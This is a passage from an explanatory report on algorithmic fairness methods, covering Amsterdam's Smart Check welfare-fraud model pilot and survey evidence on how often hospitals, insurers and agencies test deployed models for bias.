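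Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that work on these methods had achieved little. They trained 11,000 models, mostly on large census datasets, and compared methods that repair the data or constrain training with a much simpler one, which takes the most accurate model available, trained without regard to fairness, and sets a separate threshold for each group. On the census tasks, this simpler method matched or beat every other method at every level of fairness, measured by equalized odds.

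Cruz and Hardt thought earlier studies had missed this for two reasons. Researchers had usually set thresholds to make error rates exactly equal, then compared the result with methods that made them only roughly equal, which reduces accuracy less. They had also compared methods built on different underlying models. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt took each constrained model and reset its group thresholds for accuracy alone, which showed how good its scores were before the fairness method affected the decisions. A method's apparent advantage often came from better scores rather than a better way of making decisions fair.

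Their result is strong evidence against using complicated methods on tables of records, if the goal is to equalise error rates as the records measure them. It is weaker evidence against the methods described above, because the comparison included only two ways of altering the data, learning fair representations and removing correlations with the protected attribute. Both did poorly, but reweighing and relabelling were not tested. Separate thresholds also require the model's users to know each applicant's race, which Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid.

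Thresholds also don't solve the problem of wrong labels. Cruz and Hardt equalized both false positive and true positive rates, so their thresholds would be wrong on records with changed labels, for the same reason that an equalized odds constraint fails.

More recent comparisons have also found no method that works best in general. Simson and colleagues trained 5,440 models on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and a large share of the changes in fairness and performance were no bigger than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. For every method, the effect on equalized odds depended partly on how well the other features predicted the protected attribute. *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* tested ordinary steps such as oversampling and filling in missing values, which made a model fairer on German Credit but not on Adult.

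### Tests with a known bias

In all these comparisons, the researchers did not know what bias their datasets contained, and they scored the repaired models on records with that same bias. Legast and colleagues avoided both problems in their 2026 experiments with student records. They added the bias themselves, applied eight repair methods, and tested the resulting models on the untouched records.

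A small example shows why the kind of bias should matter. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 people, 50 of them qualified, but the records omit half of the qualified people in B and half of the unqualified people in A. The share of recorded people labelled qualified is then 67% in A and 33% in B, although every label is correct. Reweighing gives a weight of 1.5 to each remaining record of a qualified person in B or an unqualified person in A, and 0.75 to every other record, which restores the true rate of 50% in both groups. Relabelling also makes the rates nearly equal, but it makes 26 correct labels wrong.

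In another case, nobody is missing from the data, but a labeller has wrongly rejected 25 of the 50 qualified people in group B. Relabelling promotes 13 people in group B and demotes 13 in group A. Even if all 13 people promoted are qualified, this corrects 13 labels and makes 13 others wrong. The groups are treated more equally, but 25 labels are still wrong. Reweighing leaves all 25 original errors in place.

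The experiments largely agreed with this reasoning. The table summarises the results for random forests, which were the most accurate and stable models.

| Method | Wrong labels | Low scorers in the disadvantaged group missing | Successful members of that group and unsuccessful members of the other missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Mostly helped, but could hurt accuracy when bias was severe | Helped a lot | Helped a lot |
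| Relabelling | Made decisions fairer, with little gain in accuracy | Created strong unfairness to the other group | Created unfairness to the other group, mainly in the larger dataset |
| Leaving out the protected attribute | Helped, unless most of the records had biased labels | Helped | Helped |
| Changing uncertain decisions to reach statistical parity | Best method when bias was moderate or severe | Made decisions less fair | Created unfairness to the other group |
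| Four methods that equalise error rates | Mixed, and some bias remained | Mixed, and often harmful | Mixed |

Relabelling did worst when low scorers were missing because it can only help the group the developer has marked as disadvantaged. If weak candidates from that group never apply, the remaining ones look better than average, and relabelling further raises results that are already too high. An employer whose female applicants are unusually well qualified could make this mistake.

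Leaving out the protected attribute worked well partly because of the choice of data. In the original records, sex was almost unrelated to passing the course, and Legast and colleagues expect the method to do worse when other features reveal more about a person's group. They also tested one bias at a time. Blum and Stangl's example of two biases that hide each other suggests that methods that work well on each bias alone may fail when biases are combined.

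Testing on biased records would have led a developer to the wrong choice. In data from a science course with wrong labels, changing uncertain decisions to reach statistical parity gave some of the best results on the true records, but looked poor on the biased ones. Relabelling looked good on the biased records, even though it lost a lot of accuracy on the true ones. When the data left people out rather than mislabelling them, a model with nearly equal selection rates on the biased test set was unfair.

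### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Many researchers take it for granted that a fairer model must be less accurate. Kamiran and Calders derived the cost for a model that matches every label and has to keep the same total number of approvals:

loss of accuracy = 2 × share of A × share of B × reduction in the gap

For the lender's 100 records, closing the 30-point gap lowers accuracy by 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 30, or 14.4 percentage points. A real model usually loses less accuracy, because the changes can be made to its least certain decisions, some of which were wrong anyway.

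Accuracy here means agreement with the labels. In the college example, the fair model did worse than the unfair one on the held-out records only because the selectors' labels were wrong. When Legast and colleagues scored models on the true records, several methods improved both fairness and accuracy.

Kamiran and Calders recognised this problem and called it "debatable" to insist on accuracy when the labels come from a biased process. They still insisted on it, because any other standard would have required them to assume whose labels were wrong, and would have favoured methods built on the same assumption. This defence is fair for a researcher who has only the biased records, but weaker for a lender, which can pay someone to reread a few hundred files and then score its models on those files.

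The loss of accuracy is real when the labels are right and the groups differ. The lender in the first section would have had to accept at least 200 defaults to reach statistical parity, and repairing its data would not have changed that. The loss can also be real when a protected attribute is a proxy for something missing from the records. Kamiran and Calders describe a bank that cannot observe whether a borrower's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss. If such help is more common in some ethnic groups, using ethnicity makes the bank's predictions more accurate but is still illegal.

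Legislators and courts sometimes accept less accurate predictions by restricting the data that can be used. Men have more car accidents than women, so an insurer that knows a driver's sex can predict claims better. In March 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that, from December 2012, insurers could no longer charge women less for that reason.

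## Amsterdam's trial of a compensated welfare model

Legast and colleagues could score their repairs against records they treated as true. A city that repairs its welfare data has no such records, but it can run the repaired model on new applications and have investigators check the results. Amsterdam did this in 2023 with a model called Smart Check. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) points out that independent evaluations of working public systems are rare. Amsterdam's trial is unusually well documented because the city gave Lighthouse Reports its code and several versions of the model. Data protection law stopped the city from sharing individual cases, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals for each group.

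### What the city built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

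The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, send fewer applicants to the investigators and find errors in a larger share of those applicants' applications. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

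Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a person's score. It used 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56.

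The training data were about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that staff could interpret this term subjectively. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people in practice. Like the lender, the city had outcomes only for people its staff had already selected.

Before the pilot, the city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account, calls the council's input valuable. The designers cut the number of features and dropped age after council members objected. In March 2022 the council still advised the city to stop altogether, but the city went ahead. The council had argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's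 personal data in this way was disproportionate.

### Four measures of the first model

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model. A positive result is bad for the applicant, as with COMPAS.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share wrongly flagged | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
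| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but its size varies widely. Their false positive rate was 70% higher than Dutch applicants', while the share wrongly flagged was only 29% higher. The false discovery rate shows the opposite bias, since flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

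The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases had the "investigation-worthy" label. With base rates this far apart, the measures could not all be equal between the two groups. Some labels may also be wrong. If staff wrongly gave the label to some non-Dutch people, some of the model's apparently correct flags were mistakes, and the true false discovery rate for that group was above 33.33%.

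The city decided to equalise the share of people wrongly flagged across groups. It reasoned that an unjustified investigation does real harm, so the groups should share that burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure concerned the efficiency of the predictions, not the effect on vulnerable groups.

This choice is defensible, but it is less demanding than equal false positive rates. Suppose the city had cut the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.70%, the same as for Dutch applicants, and nothing else had changed. Only about 40% of non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants, so a non-Dutch applicant who was not worth investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one.

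### Reweighting the records

To see how the model would perform in practice, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), published the same month the city ran these tests, attributes bias in many models to their use of sensitive information such as age or gender, neither of which Smart Check used.

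The city also measured the caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The team then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This is essentially Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, so it would have left any wrong labels from caseworkers in place.

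On the older applications, the compensated model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, as the city had hoped. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city stated in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

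The bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, persisted. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened, probably because the model now flagged only the non-Dutch applicants with the strongest signs of error. A better model can sometimes narrow two gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing a trade-off between gaps as mathematically guaranteed.

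Reweighting also worsened the bias against full-time parents, whose false positive rate was already higher than other people's. The city had not noticed, because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials in a letter that a model corrected for migration background could still discriminate against, for example, women with a migration background, and that such biases would be hard to find.

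### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 (sources disagree about the exact months), the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. An employee first checked whether the flagged application deserved one, and other employees then investigated it and made the final decision.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, although the aim had been to reduce them, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than before.

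The city's final evaluation was more favorable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the city could not determine whether it discriminated. The disagreement may come partly from the lack of a proper comparison. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. Any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers therefore relies on how caseworkers had judged earlier applicants.

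In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to stop. He argued that the model unavoidably risked automating unequal treatment, and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

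### What might explain the reversal

Lighthouse Reports blames the extra investigations on a threshold that was too low. It could have been much too low if half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of new applications do. In the training data, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. Among new applicants, those odds would be multiplied by 0.07/0.93, which gives 0.096, or a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of deserving investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This calculation assumes that the cases worth investigating look the same in both sets of records, and that the other cases do too.

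A higher threshold would have corrected the number of investigations, but its effect on the bias depends on how the scores were spread within each group. If many Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate scored just above 0.56, raising the threshold would have spared them first. The city released totals only for the threshold it used, so outsiders cannot test this.

Another possible explanation is that the reweighting overcorrected. The team had chosen the weights to suit the old investigations, so if nationality was less closely related to the label among new applicants, the same weights would have biased the model against Dutch people. This could explain the result for nationality but is a poor explanation for the result for sex. The weights did not depend on sex, and the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often when the city tested it on the older applications. Something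 else must have changed between that test and the pilot, unless the difference was due to chance.

Chance is a plausible explanation for the reversal. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher. If the model were unbiased, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about one time in six. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, a gap that large would turn up about one time in thirty. The city and the journalists also compared people by age, nationality and parenthood, and each added comparison made it more likely that some gap would appear by chance. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the reversal, but one could be calculated from the group totals, so the released data can test this explanation better than the others.

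The applicants may also have changed. People who applied in the summer of 2023 may have differed from those who applied in 2021, and both groups differed from the people the city had investigated in the past. Or the investigators may have judged cases differently. Their judgement had no consequences in the earlier test, but in the pilot it could lead to a home visit. If this made them more reluctant to confirm a flag against women than against men, the recorded false positives for women would have risen even though the model had stayed the same. The totals for each group don't show whether the applicants changed or the investigators' labels did.

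When the city reran its earlier analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same.

A different design would have answered more of these questions. The city could have left a random half of the applications to caseworkers, which would have shown whether the new applicants were harder to judge. It could have had two investigators assess the same files without seeing the score, to find out how reliable the labels were. It could also have investigated a random sample of people the model had not flagged, but investigating people nobody suspected is hard to defend in a project meant to spare people unnecessary investigations.

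### What people concluded from it

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate, but he and others wanted about another year to test and improve it. This was a technically reasonable request, given how little the pilot could establish, but it would have meant that more people faced investigation because of a model the city suspected of bias. Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. His decision concerned only this model; a month earlier, the City of Amsterdam (2023) had opposed a ban on algorithms while acknowledging the risk of bias.

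De Zwart objects to the idea that the city could engineer fairness at all. He questions whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He would prefer an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought the many protocols obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. These objections would apply even if the pilot had found no bias.

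Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* emphasises that the system failed even though the city followed the usual advice on responsible AI. This is a problem for people who want stricter rules of the same kind. Amnesty International (2023) called on the Dutch government to require a human rights assessment of such systems and to forbid the use of nationality or ethnicity as a criterion. Smart Check would have met both demands, since the city had carried out such an assessment and nationality was not among the 15 features. But Amnesty also argues that public bodies should not use AI for such decisions at all, and Amsterdam eventually agreed. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on the project, said the city would not use AI to evaluate applicants again.

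Others think the trial shows that testing worked, because the city found the first model's bias before it affected anyone and stopped using the second after a few months. This is a fair defence of the pilot, but not of the earlier tests. Those tests had indicated that the reweighted model was fair, and the city relied on them when it started using the model on real applicants.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than officials, when nobody had tried to correct the officials' bias systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminated, and says the council had always thought so, but she does not see that as a reason to automate it.

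In *Afdoening motie 780*, a 2024 letter from the City of Amsterdam to its council, Groot Wassink conceded that the city could not prevent bias in its staff, because everyone has some. He announced a pilot that would add random checks to the ones staff start because of a specific signal, hoping to find out whether bias plays a part. If the city carries out the pilot, the random checks would also provide outcomes for people whom no caseworker had singled out, which Smart Check's training data lacked.

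## How often deployed systems are tested, and why so many are not

Amsterdam tested its welfare model for bias before and during the pilot, and it tested its caseworkers too. Surveys, official documents and agencies' statements to journalists suggest that many other organisations run some kind of bias test, but that thorough and regular testing is much less common.

### American hospitals

The most detailed figures come from American hospitals, which use predictive models to estimate, for example, which patients will deteriorate or miss an appointment. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals used such models in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. These hospitals reported whether all, most, some, few or none of their models had been evaluated on their own or their parent system's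 data, or answered "don't know".

| Models evaluated | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or most | 44% | 57% | 63% | 71% |
| Some or few | 29% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Any | 73% | 74% | 80% | 82% |

In the 2023 answers, 44% of hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models for bias. Adding those that had evaluated some or few raises the share to 73%. McDill's 2025 article for the University of Minnesota, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reported that only 44% of hospitals had evaluated their models for bias, and Healthcare Dive gave the same figure. That makes it look as if most hospitals do no testing, but the 73% figure counts a hospital that tested one model out of twenty the same as one that tested all of them. Neither figure measures the share of models that have been tested.

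In 2024, 21% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked about evaluating their models for bias, leaving about 5% that said they had evaluated none. The respondent was usually the chief information officer, or whoever knew most about the hospital's computer systems. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested for bias, any test results probably don't affect which models the hospital uses.

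The real rate of testing may be lower than hospitals reported. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, and those with nothing to report may have been less likely to reply. The survey also defined bias loosely. Its example was comparing false positive rates across "races, conditions, or other factors", so a hospital that had compared diabetic patients with everyone else could answer yes without looking at race or sex.

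The hospitals that lag behind in evaluating all or most of their models for bias are mostly small, rural, publicly owned or independent.

| Hospitals | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 46% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 35% | 43% |
| Non-profit | 38% | 55% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 41% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 45% | 61% |
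| Rural | 37% | 50% |
| Urban | 47% | 61% |

Independent hospitals barely improved in a year when hospitals in larger systems improved by 16 percentage points. The American Hospital Association (2026) still includes questions about AI in its survey every year, so later results should show whether the gap has kept growing.

### Insurers, medical devices and benefits agencies

Health insurers report similar rates. Sixteen American states required large insurers to complete a survey in the winter of 2024–25. Humphreys (2025), who chaired the regulators' survey group, reports in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that of 84 companies, 63 said they tested their models' outcomes for bias and 21 said they did not. The states had agreed not to use the answers to judge whether a company was obeying the law, which gave insurers less reason to exaggerate.

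Makers of medical devices disclose much less. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a summary of each device it clears. By July 2023 it had cleared 691 devices that use AI, and the summaries of only 60 reported any assessment of bias. Seventeen of those covered race or ethnicity, and one covered skin tone. Some makers may have run tests that the summaries leave out. HMP Global Learning Network describes a 2025 study of devices for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. The study found 23 devices with incomplete information about the people in the data, such as their age, sex or race, and no justification for the gaps.

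Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Cnaf, the French family benefits agency, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Its ethics committee later held a working group on discriminatory bias in a new model, in November 2025, according to minutes published by Cnaf (2025). The group discussed why some people, such as single parents, were over-represented among the high scores, and what to monitor after the launch. Cnaf has used the new model since early 2026 and says it left out the most sensitive inputs.

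Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tests its best-known model for bias. The model is used to detect fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed the benefit. It scores almost a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*. An internal analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department published a later assessment in July 2025.

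The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a safeguard that Amsterdam lacked. To limit human bias, the department sends staff a mixture of high-risk requests and requests from a control group, without telling them the score or that the model made the referral. The control group should also show what staff find when they check people the model did not rate as high-risk.

The public can verify only part of this. The IMA (2026), the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, reported in August 2026 that it was satisfied, after seeing classified information from the DWP, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Results could still differ by nationality, as the 2024 analysis found.

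### Tests of the training data

Almost all these figures are about testing finished models. The hospital survey has no question about whether anyone checked the records used to train a model, and hospitals that buy a model may never see those records. Health insurers are the exception, because regulators asked them about both data and outcomes. Of the 84 insurers, 59 said they tested their modelling data for bias, almost as many as said they tested outcomes.

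The insurers' descriptions suggest that these tests vary widely. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a staff report of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), reproduces them without company names. One insurer compares the rate of missing data, the inputs and the target across protected groups. Another compares its records with population statistics and looks for proxies. A third runs "Obermeyer-style assessments", presumably to check whether a target such as cost misrepresents what patients need. These are real dataset fairness tests, but other answers amount to "Statistical Analysis" or "industry standard approach", or describe a committee that reviews vendors. The 59 is therefore best read as the number of insurers that believe they have a process. Fewer probably run a test that would have found the bias in the health-care tool.

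Researchers have also given the data less attention. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies and found that most of the work concerned group fairness measures and corrections to a model's finished decisions. Fewer studies dealt with early stages of development or the root causes of bias.

### They cannot test, because they do not know who belongs to which group

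Every measure that compares groups requires the tester to know each person's group, and many organisations don't record it, often for defensible reasons. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists some of these reasons. European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, religion and political opinions, though the EU now makes an exception for detecting bias in some systems. American rules have expected lenders to treat people fairly without collecting or using their race, religion, national origin or sex. People may also refuse to answer, for instance if they fear discrimination when applying for a job in a field dominated by the other sex.

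Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that the DWP could not test its model for bias by race or gender "because of the design of the data systems", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* Amnesty objected that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination, and was using this to excuse itself from a legal duty.

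An organisation without this information can estimate it. American insurers most often cited two related methods that combine a person's name with their address. The simpler one, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the share of people with that surname who belong to each racial group, then adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B. If members of group B are three times as likely as other people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the chance that the applicant belongs to group B rises to 67%, by the calculation used earlier for renters and shift workers. The other method also uses the first name. One insurer estimates a person's race only when it cannot find that information in administrative or clinical records or infer it from relatives.

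Errors in these guesses affect the test result. Suppose a lender approves 60% of 800 applicants from group A and 30% of 200 from group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. The guesses are right for 90% of group A and 70% of group B.

| | Really in group A | Really in group B | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed to be in group A | 720 | 60 | 450 of 780 (58%) |
| Guessed to be in group B | 80 | 140 | 90 of 220 (41%) |

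The measured gap is only 17 points, because each guessed group contains members of the other. If the errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions within each group, then

measured gap = true gap × (b₁ − b₂)

where b₁ is the share of people guessed to be in group B who really are, and b₂ is the share of people guessed to be in group A who are really in group B. Here b₁ is 64% and b₂ is 8%, so the test finds 56% of the true gap. A lender that knows both shares can divide by the difference to recover the 30 points. To learn them, it could ask a sample of applicants for their race.

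The errors can also exaggerate a gap. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so the method has to rely heavily on address to tell them apart. Suppose the lender approves 10% of the 100 members of group B who live in segregated neighbourhoods and 50% of the 100 who live elsewhere. If the method identifies only the first 100 and wrongly assigns the rest to group A, the measured gap is 49 points instead of 30. Wang and colleagues warn that a poor proxy can lead a tester to underestimate or overestimate bias.

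Some tests need no information about groups, but they measure different things. One checks whether similar people get similar scores. The tester has to decide what counts as similar, and if the tester treats applicants from different districts as dissimilar, the college that rejected everyone from one district would pass. Another looks for the people a model serves worst, whoever they are. Wang and colleagues point out that these may be people the model happened to misclassify rather than a disadvantaged group.

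Missing data is a real obstacle to testing, but organisations sometimes overstate it. Rotterdam used age and sex as inputs to its model and still didn't test for bias on either. At least 31 of the 63 insurers that test outcomes don't use statistical methods to infer protected attributes, so they can test only the attributes they have data on. An agency as large as the DWP could also ask people to state their ethnicity voluntarily. If 1% of those requesting an advance did so, it would have nearly 10,000 records a year. For a minority that made up a tenth of those records, a referral rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. People who volunteer may differ from those who don't, but the department would learn more than it does now.

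### They do not know how to test

People who build these systems often say they would test for fairness if they knew what to measure and had the tools. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 of them at a large South American software company, including nine data scientists and four testers. The interviewees worked on four projects: translating sign language, modelling oil and energy systems, using language models in education, and recognising faces.

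All four projects did some testing, but the teams mostly improvised it. They tried the face recognition software on people with different skin tones, checked whether their data were balanced, and created artificial examples of people missing from the data. Several described using accuracy, precision and recall (the true positive rate) to look for bias. These measures can detect bias only if the tester calculates them separately for each group. One participant warned that accuracy can hide poor results when the data are unbalanced. Some admitted that they had not tested how their models would respond to large changes in the data, such as different lighting.

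The interviewees complained of unclear metrics, a lack of suitable tools, colleagues with no experience of testing AI, too little time, and too little data on under-represented groups. One described "great pressure to deliver quick results", which got in the way of analysing bias. De Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that formal definitions such as equalized odds are barely used in practice. Nepomuceno and Petrillo agree that industry has had little involvement in the research and that most of the solutions are far from ready for use.

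These interviews help explain what gets in the way, but not how often it does. They lasted 15 to 25 minutes and covered a single company, and none of the projects decided who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. In a larger 2019 study, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at technology companies and surveyed 267 more. Although the two studies were six years apart, these practitioners also lacked tools that suited their work. They wanted more help collecting better data, while researchers concentrated on algorithms.

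Lack of skill is most convincing as an explanation for skipping the harder parts of testing, such as choosing between measures that conflict, deciding how large a gap is acceptable and working out what caused it. Amsterdam had experts and advisers, and still could not explain the results of its pilot. The basic calculation is much easier. It needs only four counts for each group, and insurers already do it with free software such as Microsoft's Fairlearn. An organisation can measure a gap without knowing how to interpret it, so lack of skill is a poor reason for having no figures at all.

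Lack of time is also partly a matter of priorities. A manager who cared about the result of a bias test would schedule one, as managers do with security or billing tests.

### They have no reason to test

On this account, testing costs an organisation money and brings it little benefit. The people a biased model harms are usually patients, applicants or claimants, who rarely find out. Some organisations also assume that checking for bias is the job of whoever sold them the model.

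In 2024, 80% of the hospitals with predictive models used some from their electronic records supplier, and 50% used some they had built themselves. The 2023 survey found that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test for accuracy and bias. Paige Nong, who led the University of Minnesota study, told McDill that poorer hospitals buy models "off the shelf", and that these may suit patients very different from their own.

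Insurers rely on vendors too. They said that 55% of their models combined internal work with components from other companies, and that another 15% came entirely from outside. One insurer told regulators that it tests the applications it builds and manages, but that its survey answers mainly concerned other companies' models. Another had only begun to identify which vendors' products it needed to audit and whether it could audit them. Several hold vendors responsible for assessing bias and ask them for documents. This is reasonable if the vendor has tested the model on people similar to the insurer's members, but the vendor cannot know how the model performs for those members without data about them.

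The claim that nobody is responsible for testing has less support. Only 3% of hospitals said none of the people or committees listed in the survey was accountable for evaluating models. Two thirds had a committee specifically for predictive models, and 74% named more than one responsible party. However, a quarter named four, and when so many share a task, each can assume another is doing it. This might help explain why a fifth of hospitals don't know whether anyone has tested for bias, even though nearly all can name someone accountable.

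Organisations may also avoid testing because they fear creating evidence that could be used against them. If a lender finds an impact ratio of 0.6 and cannot correct it quickly, a court or regulator could demand to see the record showing that the lender knew about the gap and kept lending.

Events in France and Britain show that this fear is realistic. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital rights group that is taking Cnaf to court with other organisations, says it obtained an internal study from 2025 in which Cnaf acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects. The coalition submitted the study to the court. In Britain, campaigners obtained the DWP's 2024 analysis through a freedom of information request. Big Brother Watch says the department went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

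But agencies that don't test can still face scrutiny. Journalists examined the systems used by Cnaf and Rotterdam and reported that neither agency had looked for bias. Legal risk can also be a reason to test. The minutes of Cnaf's working group mention a high risk of litigation across Europe as background to its discussion.

Insurers show a slight hint of the same caution. Regulators asked 84 companies which of seven things they document about their models. Accuracy was documented by 69 and testing for bias by 63, but "unfair discrimination", insurance law's term for the discrimination it forbids, was documented by 53, the lowest figure of the seven. Some companies may be reluctant to put that term in their files, although others may think their bias tests already cover unfair discrimination.

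### What the hospital figures favour

If hospitals failed to test for bias because they lacked data on race and sex, most of them would still test for accuracy, which doesn't require such data. In 2024, 43% of hospitals did not report testing all or most of their models for bias, and 29% did not report doing so for accuracy. If hospitals that test for bias also test for accuracy, as seems likely, about two thirds of the first group were also in the second, which suggests that they do too little testing of any kind.

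Independent hospitals are 31 points behind those in larger systems on testing for bias and 35 points behind on testing for accuracy, so something other than missing information about patients' race must be holding them back. Missing data also makes it hard to explain why thorough testing for bias rose by 13 points in a year, since hospitals are unlikely to have improved their records of race and sex that quickly.

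Lack of skill is a better explanation, but hospital size matters less than it would suggest. Hospitals with 400 or more beds were only 9 points ahead of those with fewer than 100, while hospitals that belonged to a system were 31 points ahead of those that didn't. A system can employ one team to test a model for all its hospitals. The survey accepts tests on data from the whole system, so a single test may allow dozens of hospitals to answer yes, even if nobody has checked how well the model works on any one hospital's patients.

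The supplier of a hospital's electronic records seems to matter too. Thorough testing for bias rose from 45% to 64% in a year among customers of the market leader, but only from 42% to 45% among other hospitals. The market leader may have made testing easier, which would support the view that hospitals lack tools. But its customers may also be more likely to belong to large hospital systems, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

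For-profit hospitals often test models they did not build. In 2024, 79% of those with predictive models used some from third-party developers, and 83% tested all or most of their models for bias, a far higher share than among non-profit or government hospitals. The share using models they had built themselves fell from 83% to 43% in a year, but their rate of testing hardly changed. The size of that drop suggests that a few chains answered for many hospitals, so the results may reflect only a handful of decisions. They still show that organisations can test models they buy when their owners want them to.

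Together, the figures suggest that money and organisation explain the lack of testing better than missing data does. They don't show whether hospitals that don't test lack the skill or the incentive, because a rich hospital system has both more analysts and more to lose from a scandal. Researchers could separate the two with a trial that gives some independent hospitals a testing tool and an analyst's help, and pays others for each model they test without helping them. If the first group tested much more than before and the second did not, lack of skill would be the main obstacle.

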